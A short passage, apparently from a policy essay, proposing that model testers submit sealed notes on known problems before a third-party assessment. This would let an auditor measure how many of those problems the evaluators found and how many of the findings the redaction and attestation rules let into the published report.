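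The same method could show whether evaluators learn what frontline staff know. Before an assessment, the company's model testers could each submit a sealed note describing the worst problem they knew of. Afterwards, the third party would count how many of those problems the evaluators had found, and how many of those found appeared in the published report. If evaluators found few of the problems, they would need more time or better access to staff. If they found most of them but could publish hardly any, the likely cause would be the redaction and attestation rules.
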